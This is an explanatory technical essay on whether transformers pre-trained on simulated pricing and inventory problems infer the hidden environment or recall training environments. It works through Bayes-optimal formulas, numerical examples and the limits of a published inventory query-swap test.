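# Do pre-trained transformers infer the environment before they decide, or recall their training data? Context-manipulation tests and their limits

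## How a transformer is trained to make decisions from a history

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of items and outputs a prediction. In a language model, the items are pieces of words and the prediction is the next piece. Researchers also train transformers on decision problems, where the input is a record of past decisions and their results, and the output is the next decision. Such a model can set good prices in a simulated market that was not in its training data. It may work out from the record how demand behaves in that market, or it may recall similar markets from its training. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, partly because of how such models learn.

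### What goes in and what comes out

The network first turns each item of the sequence into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention computes, for every position, a weighted average of information from the positions in the sequence, and a small sub-network then transforms each result separately. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, write the operation as

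$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(QK^\top/\sqrt{D}\right)V$$

Here the network computes the matrices Q, K and V by multiplying its input by learned weights, and D is the length of the vectors. The product of Q and K scores how much each position should draw on each other position, and softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. The rows of Q are usually called "queries", but they are unrelated to the query defined below. In the models discussed here, a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones, so a decision at step 20 cannot depend on what happens at step 21. An output layer converts the last vector into an action, such as a price, or into a probability for each available action.

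Training adjusts the network's weights, which then stay fixed. In-context learning means adapting to a new problem through the input alone. Its visible sign, according to *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is that decisions improve as the input grows and information about the task accumulates. For example, when a model sets prices, it has learned in context if its hundredth price is better than its first and no weight has changed, whatever computation produced the improvement.

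### Environments, queries and histories

Much of what follows concerns OMGPT, a transformer for pricing, inventory, queueing and revenue problems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OMGPT*, set up all of these in one format. There is an environment, written $\gamma$, which is the set of hidden parameters that fix how outcomes and rewards depend on actions. At each step t the decision maker receives a query $X_t$, a description of the current situation, then takes an action $a_t$ and observes an outcome $O_t$ that includes the reward. The history is everything that has happened so far in this environment:

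$$H_t=(X_1,a_1,O_1,\ldots,X_{t-1},a_{t-1},O_{t-1})$$

The history and query together make up the context, which is the model's whole input. Wang and colleagues instead call $X_t$ the context and include it in $H_t$. Separating the history from the query is useful because some tests change only the query and others change only the history.

Write $r(X_t,a)$ for the expected reward of action a. The optimal action $a_t^\star$ is the one that maximises it for someone who knows $\gamma$. Regret is the expected reward lost by not always taking that action:

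$$\text{Regret}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(X_t,a_t^\star)-r(X_t,a_t)\right]$$

The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, a choice among several options ("arms") with unknown average payoffs. The environment is the list of those averages, and the query is always the same.

Dynamic pricing has more structure. The query describes the market, the action is a price, and the outcome is the demand at that price together with the revenue. In the main experiments of Wang and colleagues, demand follows

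$$D_t=\alpha^\top X_t-a_t\,(\beta^\top X_t)+\text{noise}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ hold six hidden numbers each. For a given query, expected demand is A at a price of zero and falls by B for each unit of price. Expected revenue is then $(A-Ba)a$, which peaks at $a^\star=A/2B$. If A is 8 and B is 4, the best price is 1, where expected demand and expected revenue are both 4. A price of 1.5 brings in an expected 3, so one step at that price adds 1 to the regret. The seller knows neither A nor B, and both change with every new query, but the twelve hidden numbers stay fixed and each sale gives some noisy information about them. The seller sees demand only at the price charged, so a seller who keeps charging the price that looks best may never find out that another is better.

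The newsvendor problem is about how much stock to order before demand is known. Each unsold unit costs h and each missed sale costs l. Wang and colleagues set l to 1 and let demand be $w^\top X_t$ plus noise spread evenly between 0 and an upper limit $\bar\epsilon$. The environment holds the four weights in w, the noise limit and the left-over cost h, and the model receives h as part of the query, since a real shopkeeper would know it. The optimal order is

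$$a_t^\star=w^\top X_t+\frac{\bar\epsilon}{1+h}$$

with $X_t$ here standing for the market description alone. The second term is a safety margin, and it shrinks as left-over stock gets more expensive. If the shop can observe all demand, including the customers it turned away, its order has no effect on what it learns. In the censored version it observes only sales, so a small order hides how much more it could have sold, and ordering extra is sometimes worth the cost for the information. There is also a version with goods that keep. Unsold stock carries over to the next step and the amount on hand joins the query; Wang and colleagues then give the optimal order as the amount above minus the stock on hand, or zero if that is negative.

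### Training on simulated problems

The training data come from a simulator because the method requires the optimal price, which nobody knows in a real market. The programmer chooses $\gamma$ in the simulation and can therefore compute the optimal price.

Pre-training starts with an environment prior, the distribution from which the simulator draws environments. For pricing, Wang and colleagues draw every entry of $\alpha$ evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 and every entry of $\beta$ evenly from 0.05 to 1.05. For each environment the simulator then generates a history of up to 100 steps. Something has to choose the actions in that history, and this is the job of the behaviour policy, which need not be good. Next, the simulator labels every step with the optimal action for that step's query. The label is generally not the action in the history: a record may contain a price of 1.5 at a step where the label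 is 1. Finally, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to bring the model's outputs close to the labels, averaged over n environments and T steps:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\left(\text{TF}_\theta(H_t^{(i)},X_t^{(i)}),\,a_t^{(i)\star}\right)$$

TF stands for the transformer and $\ell$ for the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction. Wang and colleagues use squared error for pricing and absolute error for the newsvendor problem. For bandits they use cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability on the correct arm. The Bayes-optimal decision function is the rule that minimises the expected loss given the history and the prior. The objective has no term for estimating $\gamma$. The environment enters the objective only through the labels, so if the trained network estimates the environment, it does so as a by-product of predicting actions.

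The network is small by current standards, with 12 layers and vectors of 256 numbers. Its input alternates between items that combine the latest outcome with the new query and items that hold an action, so choosing the hundredth price means processing 199 items. Wang and colleagues drew a pool of one million simulated samples in advance and trained on it for 50 rounds. For the remaining 80 rounds, they mixed in histories generated by the partly trained model, because its input in use will be histories of this kind. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) describes the same two-phase scheme.

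The choice of behaviour policy can affect whether the model learns to infer the environment from demand. In the pool, each action is the optimal action plus noise, and the noise becomes rarer as the history grows. It is always present in the first four steps, but by step 100 it is present only one time in five. The past prices in these histories are therefore clues to the environment, even without the demand that followed them. A model could lower its training loss by extrapolating from the prices and relying less on demand. In deployment, the past prices are the model's own, so they no longer provide this clue.

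### Putting the model to work

For each test, the simulator draws a new environment and hides it from the model. The history starts empty, so the first price can reflect only the query $X_1$ and what the model learned in training about typical environments. The environment returns a demand, and both the price and the demand go into the history before the next query arrives. Each price earns a reward and also determines what evidence the model will have at the next step, but the training labels reflect only the reward.

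The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, or DPT, was an earlier model of this kind. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested it in two modes in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. In the offline mode, DPT receives a finished record that someone else collected and takes the action with the highest probability. In the online mode, the history starts empty and the model samples each action from its output probabilities. Their bandit experiments have five arms, and the simulator draws each arm's average payoff evenly between 0 and 1. Before any evidence comes in, each arm is equally likely to be the best, so a well-trained model should give each a probability of about one fifth. Sampling from those probabilities makes the model try different arms, though no one trained it to explore. As results accumulate, the probabilities should concentrate on one arm and the model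 should explore less.

### Optimal actions or a learner's actions

DPT's training objective closely resembles the one above. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{j}-\log M_\theta(a^\star\mid s_{\text{query}},D_j)$$

where $M_\theta$ is the model, $s_{\text{query}}$ is the query and $D_j$ is the first j entries of the history. The differences from OMGPT lie mostly in the data. Lee and colleagues draw the query separately from the history, and one label serves for every length of history. For bandits, their behaviour policy picks the arms with random frequencies that have nothing to do with which arm is best, so these histories lack the clue that OMGPT's training pool contains. The history also need not be in order of time. Wang and colleagues keep the order, on the ground that in a market that changes abruptly the model should rely on what happened after the change.

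Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced a year before DPT, trains the same kind of network with a different target. They ran an ordinary learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved its entire record on each, from the first clumsy attempts to competent play. The transformer then learns to predict the algorithm's own next action:

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)}\mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

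Here $h_{t-1}$ is the record so far, $o_t$ is the current observation (called the query above) and $a_t$ is the action the algorithm took, even if it was a mistake. Because the algorithm improves over the record, predicting its actions well requires predicting the improvement, provided the input is long enough to show it. As a check, Laskin and colleagues trained a comparison model only on records of expert play, which contain no trial and error to imitate. That model did poorly on a ten-armed bandit.

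*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) puts Algorithm Distillation and DPT into one framework, in which they differ in what information the source of the labels has. In Algorithm Distillation the labels come from an algorithm that, like the transformer, has only the history, while in DPT they come from an expert that knows the environment. A transformer trained by Algorithm Distillation can therefore succeed by copying the algorithm's procedure. The DPT expert never had to learn anything, so it has no such procedure to copy, and training has to produce a way to choose an action from the history. The question of whether the transformer infers the environment or recalls its training data is therefore sharper for DPT and OMGPT.

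Perfect labels are available only in simple simulators. For harder tasks, *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) relabels the whole record with the actions of a learning algorithm's final policy. Algorithm Distillation was also applied to large collections of tasks before DPT was, though it had limited success on unseen tasks. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues have since scaled up DPT in *Vintix II* (2026) and report stronger results.

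### New environments with near neighbours

On pricing and newsvendor problems, OMGPT had lower regret over 100 steps than the established algorithms Wang and colleagues compared it with. They say that the test environments differ from all the training environments "with probability 1". This is true for pricing because the prior is continuous, so two independent draws of twelve real numbers never coincide exactly. But their queueing task has only 36 possible environments, from six arrival rates and six costs, and a large training set will contain all of them.

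Even for pricing, many new test environments will be fairly close to one in the training data. A grid with three values for each of the twelve parameters has 531,441 points, about half the number of samples in the training pool. If the pool covered the prior as evenly as such a grid, every test environment would have a training environment within a sixth of the range on every parameter. Random draws leave bigger gaps than a grid, so some test environments will be farther away than that.

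In the pricing problem, a model could score almost as well by identifying a similar training market and pricing for that market as by estimating the true demand curve. This is because a price that misses the optimum reduces expected revenue by only B times the square of the error. In the example with A at 8 and B at 4, charging 1.1 instead of 1 loses 0.04 out of an expected revenue of 4, or one per cent. Moeini and colleagues report a similar suspicion that earlier networks, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for reward), matched each test task to its nearest neighbours among the training tasks and acted accordingly. That would explain why those networks did well only on tasks similar to those in training.

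## What inference and recall would each predict

"Matching a new market to a similar one from training" can mean two different things. A model might find the stored record that most resembles its whole input and return that record's price. Or it might use the history to infer which stored market it is probably in, then calculate the best price for the current query in that market. Wang and colleagues contrast memorising the training data with inferring the environment and applying a decision rule to it. A model that identifies a stored market and then calculates a price does some of both. Covering the possibilities therefore takes three hypotheses, each a function from a history H and a query X to an action.

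*Case lookup* treats the context as a single object. Let $(H_i,X_i)$ be the training contexts, $a_i^\star$ their labels, and d some measure of how different two contexts are. Then

$$f_{\text{case}}(H,X)=a_j^\star,\qquad j=\arg\min_i\, d\big((H,X),(H_i,X_i)\big)$$

Under recall, the model outputs a stored action unchanged, without calculating anything new for the query. *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models doing arithmetic, between relying on similar sums and following the rules of addition. Models trained to recite the rules step by step on numbers of up to five digits could then add numbers of up to twelve digits.

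Under both *recall of training environments* and *inference over the full prior*, the model uses the history to judge which environment it is in, then separately applies a decision rule to the query. The two hypotheses differ only in which environments the model treats as possible.

### The Bayes-optimal decision function

Suppose someone knows the environment prior $p(\gamma)$ and sees H and X. The environment is still uncertain, and so is the label, the optimal action $a^\star(X,\gamma)$. The expected loss of an action a is the average of $\ell(a,a^\star(X,\gamma))$ over all environments, weighted by how probable each one is given the history. The training objective averages this quantity over contexts. A function with no restrictions can choose its output for each context separately, so the best one minimises the expected loss context by context:

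$$f^\star(H,X)=\arg\min_a\int \ell\big(a,a^\star(X,\gamma)\big)\,p(\gamma\mid H)\,d\gamma$$

The weights $p(\gamma\mid H)$ are the posterior, meaning the prior updated on the evidence. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\gamma\mid H)\propto p(\gamma)\prod_{s<t}P(O_s\mid X_s,a_s,\gamma)$$

An environment gains weight if it made the observed outcomes likely.

This form rests on two assumptions. Queries must follow the same distribution in every environment, since otherwise the query would be evidence about $\gamma$. The behaviour policy must also have chosen past actions from the history alone, so that their probabilities are the same under every $\gamma$ and cancel out. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* shows that, under these assumptions, the same function is optimal for every such policy. In OMGPT's initial training pool, past prices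 are evidence about the environment, so the exact optimum for that pool would also use them.

The query enters $f^\star$ only through $a^\star(X,\gamma)$, and the history only through the posterior. Wang and colleagues build their test for memorisation on this split. They ask whether the trained network satisfies

$$\text{TF}(H,X)=\hat a\big(X,\hat\gamma(H)\big)$$

for some inference function $\hat\gamma$ and some decision rule $\hat a$. As it stands, every function of H and X satisfies this equation, because $\hat\gamma$ could simply copy the history. The equation excludes something only if $\hat\gamma$ has to be an estimate of the environment and $\hat a$ the right action for that estimate. Case lookup then fails. Recall of training environments still passes, so a network that satisfies the equation may never consider an environment outside its training set.

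### What each loss produces

The loss determines which summary of the posterior the model should output. Suppose that, given the history, the optimal action is 1 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.35 and 6 with probability 0.25.

Under cross-entropy, the model outputs a probability $p_j$ for each action $j$. If $q_j$ is the posterior probability that action $j$ is optimal, the expected loss is $-\sum_j q_j\log p_j$, which is smallest when every $p_j$ equals $q_j$. The ideal output is therefore the posterior distribution of the optimal action, here 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Drawing an action from this distribution is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling.

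Under squared error, the expected loss is $\sum_j q_j(a-a_j)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the posterior mean, 2.6. Under absolute error, the best output is the posterior median, 2, because half the probability lies on either side of it.

A pricing model trained with squared error may thus infer perfectly and still output 2.6, which is not the best price in any of the possible environments. This output is the mean of the optimal prices, which can differ from the best price for an average market. If demand at a price of zero is 8 and the slope B is equally likely to be 2 or 4, the optimal prices are 2 and 1, with a mean of 1.5, but the best price for the average slope of 3 is 1.33. The model may therefore need the whole posterior rather than a single best guess at the environment.

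Choosing the best prediction of the label can also lose revenue. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* gives an example with two equally likely markets and no query. In one, expected demand is 2 minus the price, and the best price is 1. In the other, expected demand is 0.8 minus a fifth of the price, and the best price is 2. Posterior averaging starts at 1.5, the average of the two best prices, where expected demand is 0.5 in both markets. The seller therefore cannot learn from sales which market it is in, so the posterior stays at one half each and the price stays at 1.5 forever. This loses 0.25 of expected revenue per step in the first market and 0.05 in the second.

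The trained networks did not get stuck in this way. According to the paper, a network is roughly $f^\star$ plus small errors, and the errors make it explore. In a test with four possible environments, the network had lower regret than exact posterior averaging on linear bandits, where the reward is a weighted sum of the action's coordinates. In another test, with twenty-armed bandits, it did better than exact posterior sampling. Regret is therefore a poor guide to whether a model infers the environment, because a model that infers perfectly can get less reward than one that deviates from $f^\star$.

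### Recall is inference over a shorter list

To get recall of training environments, replace the prior by the n environments in the training set, with equal weight on each:

$$f_{\text{recall}}(H,X)=\arg\min_a\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i(H)\,\ell\big(a,a^\star(X,\gamma_i)\big),\qquad w_i(H)=\frac{P(H\mid\gamma_i)}{\sum_k P(H\mid\gamma_k)}$$

Here $P(H\mid\gamma)$ is the product of outcome probabilities from Bayes' rule above. A model that recalls training environments also has a posterior, updates it with each outcome and applies a decision rule to the query. It still infers the environment, and the only difference is that its candidates are limited to those in the training set.

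Research on simpler prediction tasks already uses this pair of formulas. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict the values of noisy linear functions. Their recall formula is a weighted average of the training functions, with weights proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w_i^\top x_j\big)^2\Big)$$

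so a function loses weight as its squared errors on the examples add up. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, call the two formulas the memorising and the generalising predictor. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) describes recall as "a finite lookup-and-mix computation": the model looks up a prediction for each stored task and mixes them by their posterior weights.

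Memorising can mean storing the training environments rather than particular histories from them. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained networks on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. A network that memorises in their sense stores the chains' transition probabilities and identifies which training chain produced a sequence, even if that sequence was not in its training data. A test on new histories from old environments will therefore not expose this kind of memorising.

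How much of the training data is fixed determines which of the three functions fits it best. If training reuses a finite list of contexts, case lookup returns every stored label and has zero loss. If the environments are fixed but the histories are always new, recall minimises the training loss exactly. Inference over the full prior does so only if training keeps drawing new environments. Raventós and colleagues therefore call a network "non-Bayesian" if it trained on a finite set of tasks but behaves as though any task were possible, since its training loss is then above the minimum. Wurgaft and colleagues accept the same formulas but object to the label, because such a network is Bayes-optimal for the distribution that the tasks came from. They argue that training can favour this network because it is simpler than one that stores every task.

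The formulas also imply that a match with $f^\star$ does not always distinguish inference from recall. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* compares the network's prices with those of $f^\star$ and finds them nearly equal. But its pricing examples of this use 16 or 100 possible environments, with the same ones in training and testing. When the prior is a short list of environments that all appear in training, recall and inference over the full prior are the same function, so no result can favour one over the other.

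### A market with one unknown number

A small pricing problem shows where the three hypotheses part. Demand is $\alpha X$ minus the price, plus noise, so expected revenue peaks at a price of $\alpha X/2$. The prior for $\alpha$ is uniform between 6 and 10. By chance, the training set contains only markets with $\alpha=6$ and $\alpha=10$, and the query in them is always $X=1$. The labels are therefore 3 and 5. The model then trades for a long time at $X=1$ in one market, and its next query is either 1 again or 2. The three hypotheses predict these prices:

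| True α | Next query X | Case lookup | Recall of training environments | Inference over the full prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 9 |

The new market has $\alpha=9$. At any given price, its demand is on average 1 below that of the $\alpha=10$ market and 3 above that of the $\alpha=6$ market. The most similar stored record comes from the $\alpha=10$ market, so case lookup returns 5. Recall also settles on $\alpha=10$. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 2, each sale on average multiplies the odds of 10 against 6 by e, or about 2.7, and after twenty sales the odds are typically near 500 million to one. Neither value is right, but recall has no other candidates, so it charges 10/2 = 5. Inference over the full prior converges on 9 and charges 4.5.

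Suppose the query changes to $X=2$ and the history stays the same. Every stored context has $X=1$, so the most similar one does not change and case lookup still returns 5. Recall applies the decision rule to its estimate and charges 10 × 2/2 = 10, while full inference charges 9.

A query swap thus separates case lookup from the two hypotheses that apply a decision rule, but it cannot separate those two from each other, because they agree on every query in the market with $\alpha=10$. After a long history, only a new environment can tell them apart. The swap also works only if the training data contain nothing close to the altered context. If the simulator had also produced $X=2$ in the market with $\alpha=10$, the label there would have been 10, and case lookup could have returned it. The published query swap, on an inventory problem, must meet the same condition.

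With $\alpha=9$ and $X=2$, the expected earnings are 81 for the best price, 80 for recall, and 65 for case lookup. A test that only checks whether actions are close to optimal would detect case lookup but not recall. Telling recall from full inference requires comparing the chosen prices with those each formula predicts.

A series of new environments would show the difference more clearly than one. As the true $\alpha$ rises from 6 to 10, recall's price at $X=1$ jumps from 3 to 5 when $\alpha$ passes 8, while the price under full inference rises steadily. More training environments make the steps smaller. With 41 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ in training, recall's price would never be more than 0.025 from the optimum after a long history, and behaviour would barely distinguish the two hypotheses. Experiments that vary the number of training environments therefore need a range in which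 the two formulas still give noticeably different prices.

The predictions are different when the history is short. Under squared error, both formulas start at a price of 4, the average of the possible optimal prices. After one sale in which demand and price add up to 9, recall gives 4.46 and full inference gives 4.14. The recall price passes close to the true optimum of 4.5 as it rises to 5, so a single good price early on is weak evidence for full inference. The two formulas also differ for a while in a training environment. With $\alpha=10$ and five sales whose average exactly matches what that market predicts, recall already gives 5.00, while full inference still gives 4.64 because the data have not ruled out values such as 9.5. Gibson and colleagues similarly point out that identifying a stored Markov chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one.

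### Mixtures and estimators without a prior

A trained network may not match any of these functions exactly, so *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares a network with the Bayes-optimal predictor without assuming that the network implements it.

One possibility is a mixture. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network's output as

$$h=p\,M+(1-p)\,G$$

where M is the memorising predictor, G is the generalising one, and p depends on the training set and the length of training. In the example with $\alpha=9$ and $X=2$, such a network would charge 9 + p, so a price of 9.4 would mean 40 per cent recall. With three fitted parameters governing p in each task, this formula explained on average 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions on linear regression. The validation covers sequences from training tasks, and the authors leave its extension to new tasks for later work. *What does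 a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers a network's implied prior from its predictions and likewise finds it moving from memorising towards generalising as training tasks become more numerous.

In a fixed mixture, the pull towards 10 remains however long the history gets. A Bayesian model whose prior puts extra weight on the training environments would lose that pull, because a long record from the market with $\alpha=9$ would rule out 6 and 10, and its price would go to 9.

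A network could also estimate the environment without a prior. In the example, least squares would estimate $\alpha$ as the average of demand plus price. After a long history this gives 4.5 at $X=1$ and 9 at $X=2$, exactly as full inference does. Early on, it can be further off. If demand and price add up to 12 at the first sale, least squares leads to a price of 6, while no posterior over values between 6 and 10 can lead to a price above 5. Ridge regression, which pulls the least-squares estimate towards zero, lies in between. Raventós and colleagues use it as their full-prior formula because it is exactly Bayes-optimal for a normal prior centred on zero, but it is not Bayes-optimal for a uniform prior.

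Some evidence comes from a version of OMGPT with a second output that predicts demand. On markets with eight unknown parameters, Wang and colleagues found that this output predicted demand about as well as ridge regression when the history held more than ten sales, and better when it held fewer. They attribute the advantage to prior knowledge from training, which matters most when data are scarce. The result is evidence against a generic estimator, at least for the demand output. It does not favour full inference over recall, because recalling a list of training markets would also supply prior knowledge.

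Other departures from Bayes' rule are more systematic. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on an estimation task came very close to the Bayes-optimal estimates, but weighted the evidence differently when the input length changed. With twice as many observations as in training, each one counted about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes. Such a network still infers, but its uncertainty falls more slowly than it should.

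General tests for Bayesian behaviour cannot distinguish recall from full inference either. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) counts a transformer as a posterior sampler if its actions could come from some prior together with a decision rule that depends only on the environment. The definition allows any prior, including one limited to the training environments.

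## Replacing the query while keeping the history

Wang and colleagues wanted to make sure that training contained nothing close to the altered context, so they used the version of the newsvendor problem in which unsold goods carry over to the next period. In this version, the history determines the stock on hand, which is part of the query. Changing the stock while keeping the history therefore produces a combination that could not have occurred in training.

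### The inventory experiment

The query has three parts: the stock on hand $I_t$, the left-over cost h, and four numbers $\tilde X_t$ that describe the market. Stock starts at zero, and after each step's demand $D_t$ it becomes

$$I_{t+1}=\max\{0,\;a_t-D_t\}$$

Written out, the optimal order described earlier is

$$a_t^\star=\max\Big\{0,\;w^\top\tilde X_t+\frac{\bar\epsilon}{1+h}-I_t\Big\}$$

The first two terms together give the target, the amount the shop should have in hand before customers arrive. The simulator draws each of the four weights in w uniformly between 0 and 3, the noise limit $\bar\epsilon$ between 1 and 10, h between 0.5 and 2, and each market number between 0 and 3. With these ranges, the target averages about 11.5.

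Wang and colleagues trained the model on ordinary data, in which the stock always follows from the history. They then took 1,000 random environments and, at step 50, replaced the query with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, leaving the history and environment unchanged. The swap presumably changes only the stock, because the replacement is a single number and the simulator draws new market numbers at every step. However, they describe the whole query as a function of the history.

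Suppose that $w^\top\tilde X_t$ is 8, the noise limit is 6 and h is 1. The target is then 8 + 6/2 = 11. With a stock of 1, the optimal order is 10. If the swap changes the stock to 7, the optimal order drops to 4. A model that retrieves the most similar stored context, with similarity based mainly on the long history, would retrieve the same case as before and still order 10.

The swap shifted the optimal order in most of the 1,000 environments, and the model's orders shifted with it. Their errors, measured against the new optimum, stayed centred near zero but spread more widely than before the swap. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model infers the optimal decision, at least implicitly, rather than relying on memorised training data.

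They show the shift in a histogram without giving its average, but the formulas allow an estimate. The past orders in these histories are close to optimal, so the shop usually ends a step with little or nothing left. The natural stock averages about 0.6 and is zero in more than half of all cases, while the replacement stock averages 5. The optimal order therefore falls by about four units on average. A model that ignored the new stock would order about four units too many, which is ruled out because the errors are centred near zero.

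The published set-up defines the action inconsistently, which affects what the swap tests. In the equation for the next step's stock, and in the constraint that the action be at least $I_t$, the action is the total stock after ordering. In the formula for the optimum, it is the amount ordered. The result fits the amount ordered. If the action were the total stock, the optimum would equal the target whenever the stock was below it, and the swap would leave about nine in ten optimal actions unchanged.

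### What the training loss leaves open

Training penalises errors only on contexts that occur in training. The swapped contexts have zero probability under the training distribution, so two functions can have the same training loss and still give different orders after the swap.

Here is such a pair. Write $S(H,X)$ for the model's estimate of the target, and $q(H)$ for the stock worked out from the last action and the last demand in the history. Then compare

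$$f_1(H,X)=S(H,X)-I_t\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(H,X)=S(H,X)-q(H)$$

In training, $I_t$ always equals $q(H)$, so the two functions give the same output on every training input. After the swap in the example above, $f_1$ orders 4 and $f_2$ orders 10. Both estimate the environment equally well and apply a sensible rule to the estimate, and they differ only in where they get the stock figure.

A failed swap would therefore not have shown that the model memorises, because a model that infers the market perfectly could also fail if it computes the stock from the history. The successful swap shows that this network, when it generalises, mostly takes the stock from the query. This is unsurprising, since the query already contains the number, while computing it from the history takes an extra step.

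A network could also use both the history and the query. If it gave a weight of 0.1 to the stock implied by the history and 0.9 to the stock in the query, it would over-order by about 0.4 units on average, and by more when the change in stock was larger. If each error were plotted against the size of that change, the slope would measure the network's reliance on the history, and a flat line would mean that it uses only the query.

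Using an inventory problem does avoid one difficulty. In a pricing problem, a researcher might create unseen pairs by training on large queries only in weak markets, then testing a large query in a strong market. But a model trained on such data could reasonably treat a large query as evidence of a weak market, so the right answer to the test would be unclear. Wang and colleagues assume that the query adds no information about the environment once the history is known. The stock satisfies this assumption because it follows from the history. The formula for the Bayes-optimal decision function therefore gives a clear answer even for the swapped pair, although nothing in training forces the network to produce that answer.

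### New stock levels as well as new combinations

Most of the replacement stock values are unusual in themselves, so the swap is less clean than it would be with ordinary values that had never followed that history. A shop that orders optimally is left with at most $\bar\epsilon/(1+h)$ units, which is 6.7 in the most extreme market the simulator can draw and about 2.5 in an average one. Noise in past orders can add about one more unit. Nearly a quarter of the replacement values are above 7.7 and so lie beyond almost anything in the initial training pool. Half of the replacement values are above 5, a level that natural stock exceeds in about 0.3 per cent of cases.

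This makes the result more impressive in one way, because the model has to handle unusual stock levels as well as unusual combinations. It also makes the wider spread harder to interpret. The model may be less accurate because the stock is inconsistent with the history, or just because such large stocks were rare in its training data. Comparing swapped contexts with unswapped ones that have the same large stock could separate these explanations.

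For smaller replacement values, the altered context may be closer to possible training data than it looks. For example, suppose a history ends with a stock of 1, which is then changed to 3. The stock would have been 3 if demand at the last step had been two units lower. The altered context differs from that possible one in only one number out of several hundred, and the optimal orders for the two are almost the same. This argument applies to about a quarter of the swaps, those in which the new stock is no larger than the market could have produced.

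Large replacement values also test a part of the rule that training hardly covers: order nothing when the stock exceeds the target. If past orders are optimal, the stock never exceeds the next target, so this part almost never applies. After the swap, it applies in about one case in ten. A network that had learned only to subtract the stock from the target would output a negative order in these cases. Reporting results for these cases separately would show whether the network had learned the whole rule or only the subtraction.

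### A rule that only subtracts

One more unit of stock reduces the optimal order by one unit in every environment, as long as the stock is below the target. The model does not need to know anything about the market to make this adjustment. It can subtract the change in stock from the order it would have placed before the swap.

A kind of case lookup could also pass the swap without estimating the weights w or computing a target for itself. A model might find the most similar stored case, add that case's order and stock to recover the target, and then subtract the new stock. The swap is therefore evidence against case lookup as defined earlier, which returns the stored action unchanged, but not against this version.

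Accuracy in unswapped contexts is better evidence against this hybrid. The target depends on ten numbers: the four weights, the four market numbers, the noise limit and h. A grid with four values for each has about a million points, as many as the training pool has samples. If the stored cases covered the possibilities that evenly, and the model compared cases on exactly these ten numbers, its orders would still be off by about 1.1 units on a typical step. Errors well below that would rule the hybrid out. Wang and colleagues show the errors as boxplots but don't give a number for their spread in the text.

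The width also matters because a model could produce errors centred near zero, both before and after the swap, without using the history. It could assume average weights and an average noise limit, compute the target from the current market numbers and h, and subtract the stock. Its errors would typically be about three units in size. So errors centred on the optimum do not by themselves show that the model has inferred anything about the particular market.

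The market numbers would make a more demanding query because the right response depends on the environment. If one market number rises by 1, the target rises by that number's weight, which can be anywhere between 0 and 3. A model can get this right only if it has learned the weight from the history. But the simulator already draws the market numbers independently of the history, so replacing them with other values from the same range produces an ordinary test context. The part of the query that Wang and colleagues could swap out of distribution requires no knowledge of the environment.

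### What recall of training environments would score

To see whether the swap could detect recall of training environments, one can work out what a model that does nothing else would order. Wang and colleagues provide most of what is needed, because they computed the Bayes-optimal decision function for inventory problems with a short list of possible environments. Demand noise in these problems is spread evenly between 0 and $\bar\epsilon$, which makes the posterior simple. At step t, environment i has the weight

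$$p(\gamma_i\mid H)\;\propto\;\bar\epsilon_i^{\,-(t-1)}\quad\text{if}\quad 0\le D_s-w_i^\top\tilde X_s\le\bar\epsilon_i\ \text{ for every past step } s$$

and zero otherwise. A single impossible demand eliminates an environment. Among those that remain, the ones with less noise get more weight, because they predicted the observed demands more sharply. The model then computes the optimal order in each remaining environment and takes the weighted median, as the absolute-error loss requires.

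Replacing the short list with the training environments turns this into a baseline for recall. However, the history of a new market may contain demands that are impossible in every stored market, which would make all the weights zero. The baseline would therefore have to tolerate small violations, for instance by choosing the stored market that fits the observed demands with the smallest error.

Such a baseline would do well. Because the model receives h directly, only five numbers have to be inferred from the history, the four weights and the noise limit. A grid with 16 values for each has about a million points. If the training pool covered the possibilities that evenly, the closest stored market would typically give a target within about 0.2 units of the true one. The real error would be somewhat larger, because random draws leave larger gaps and the history may not be enough to identify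 the closest market. An ordinary least-squares fit to 49 observed demands would be off by about half a unit. Full inference also has to rely on those 49 demands, so its errors would be hard to tell apart from those of recall in a plot.

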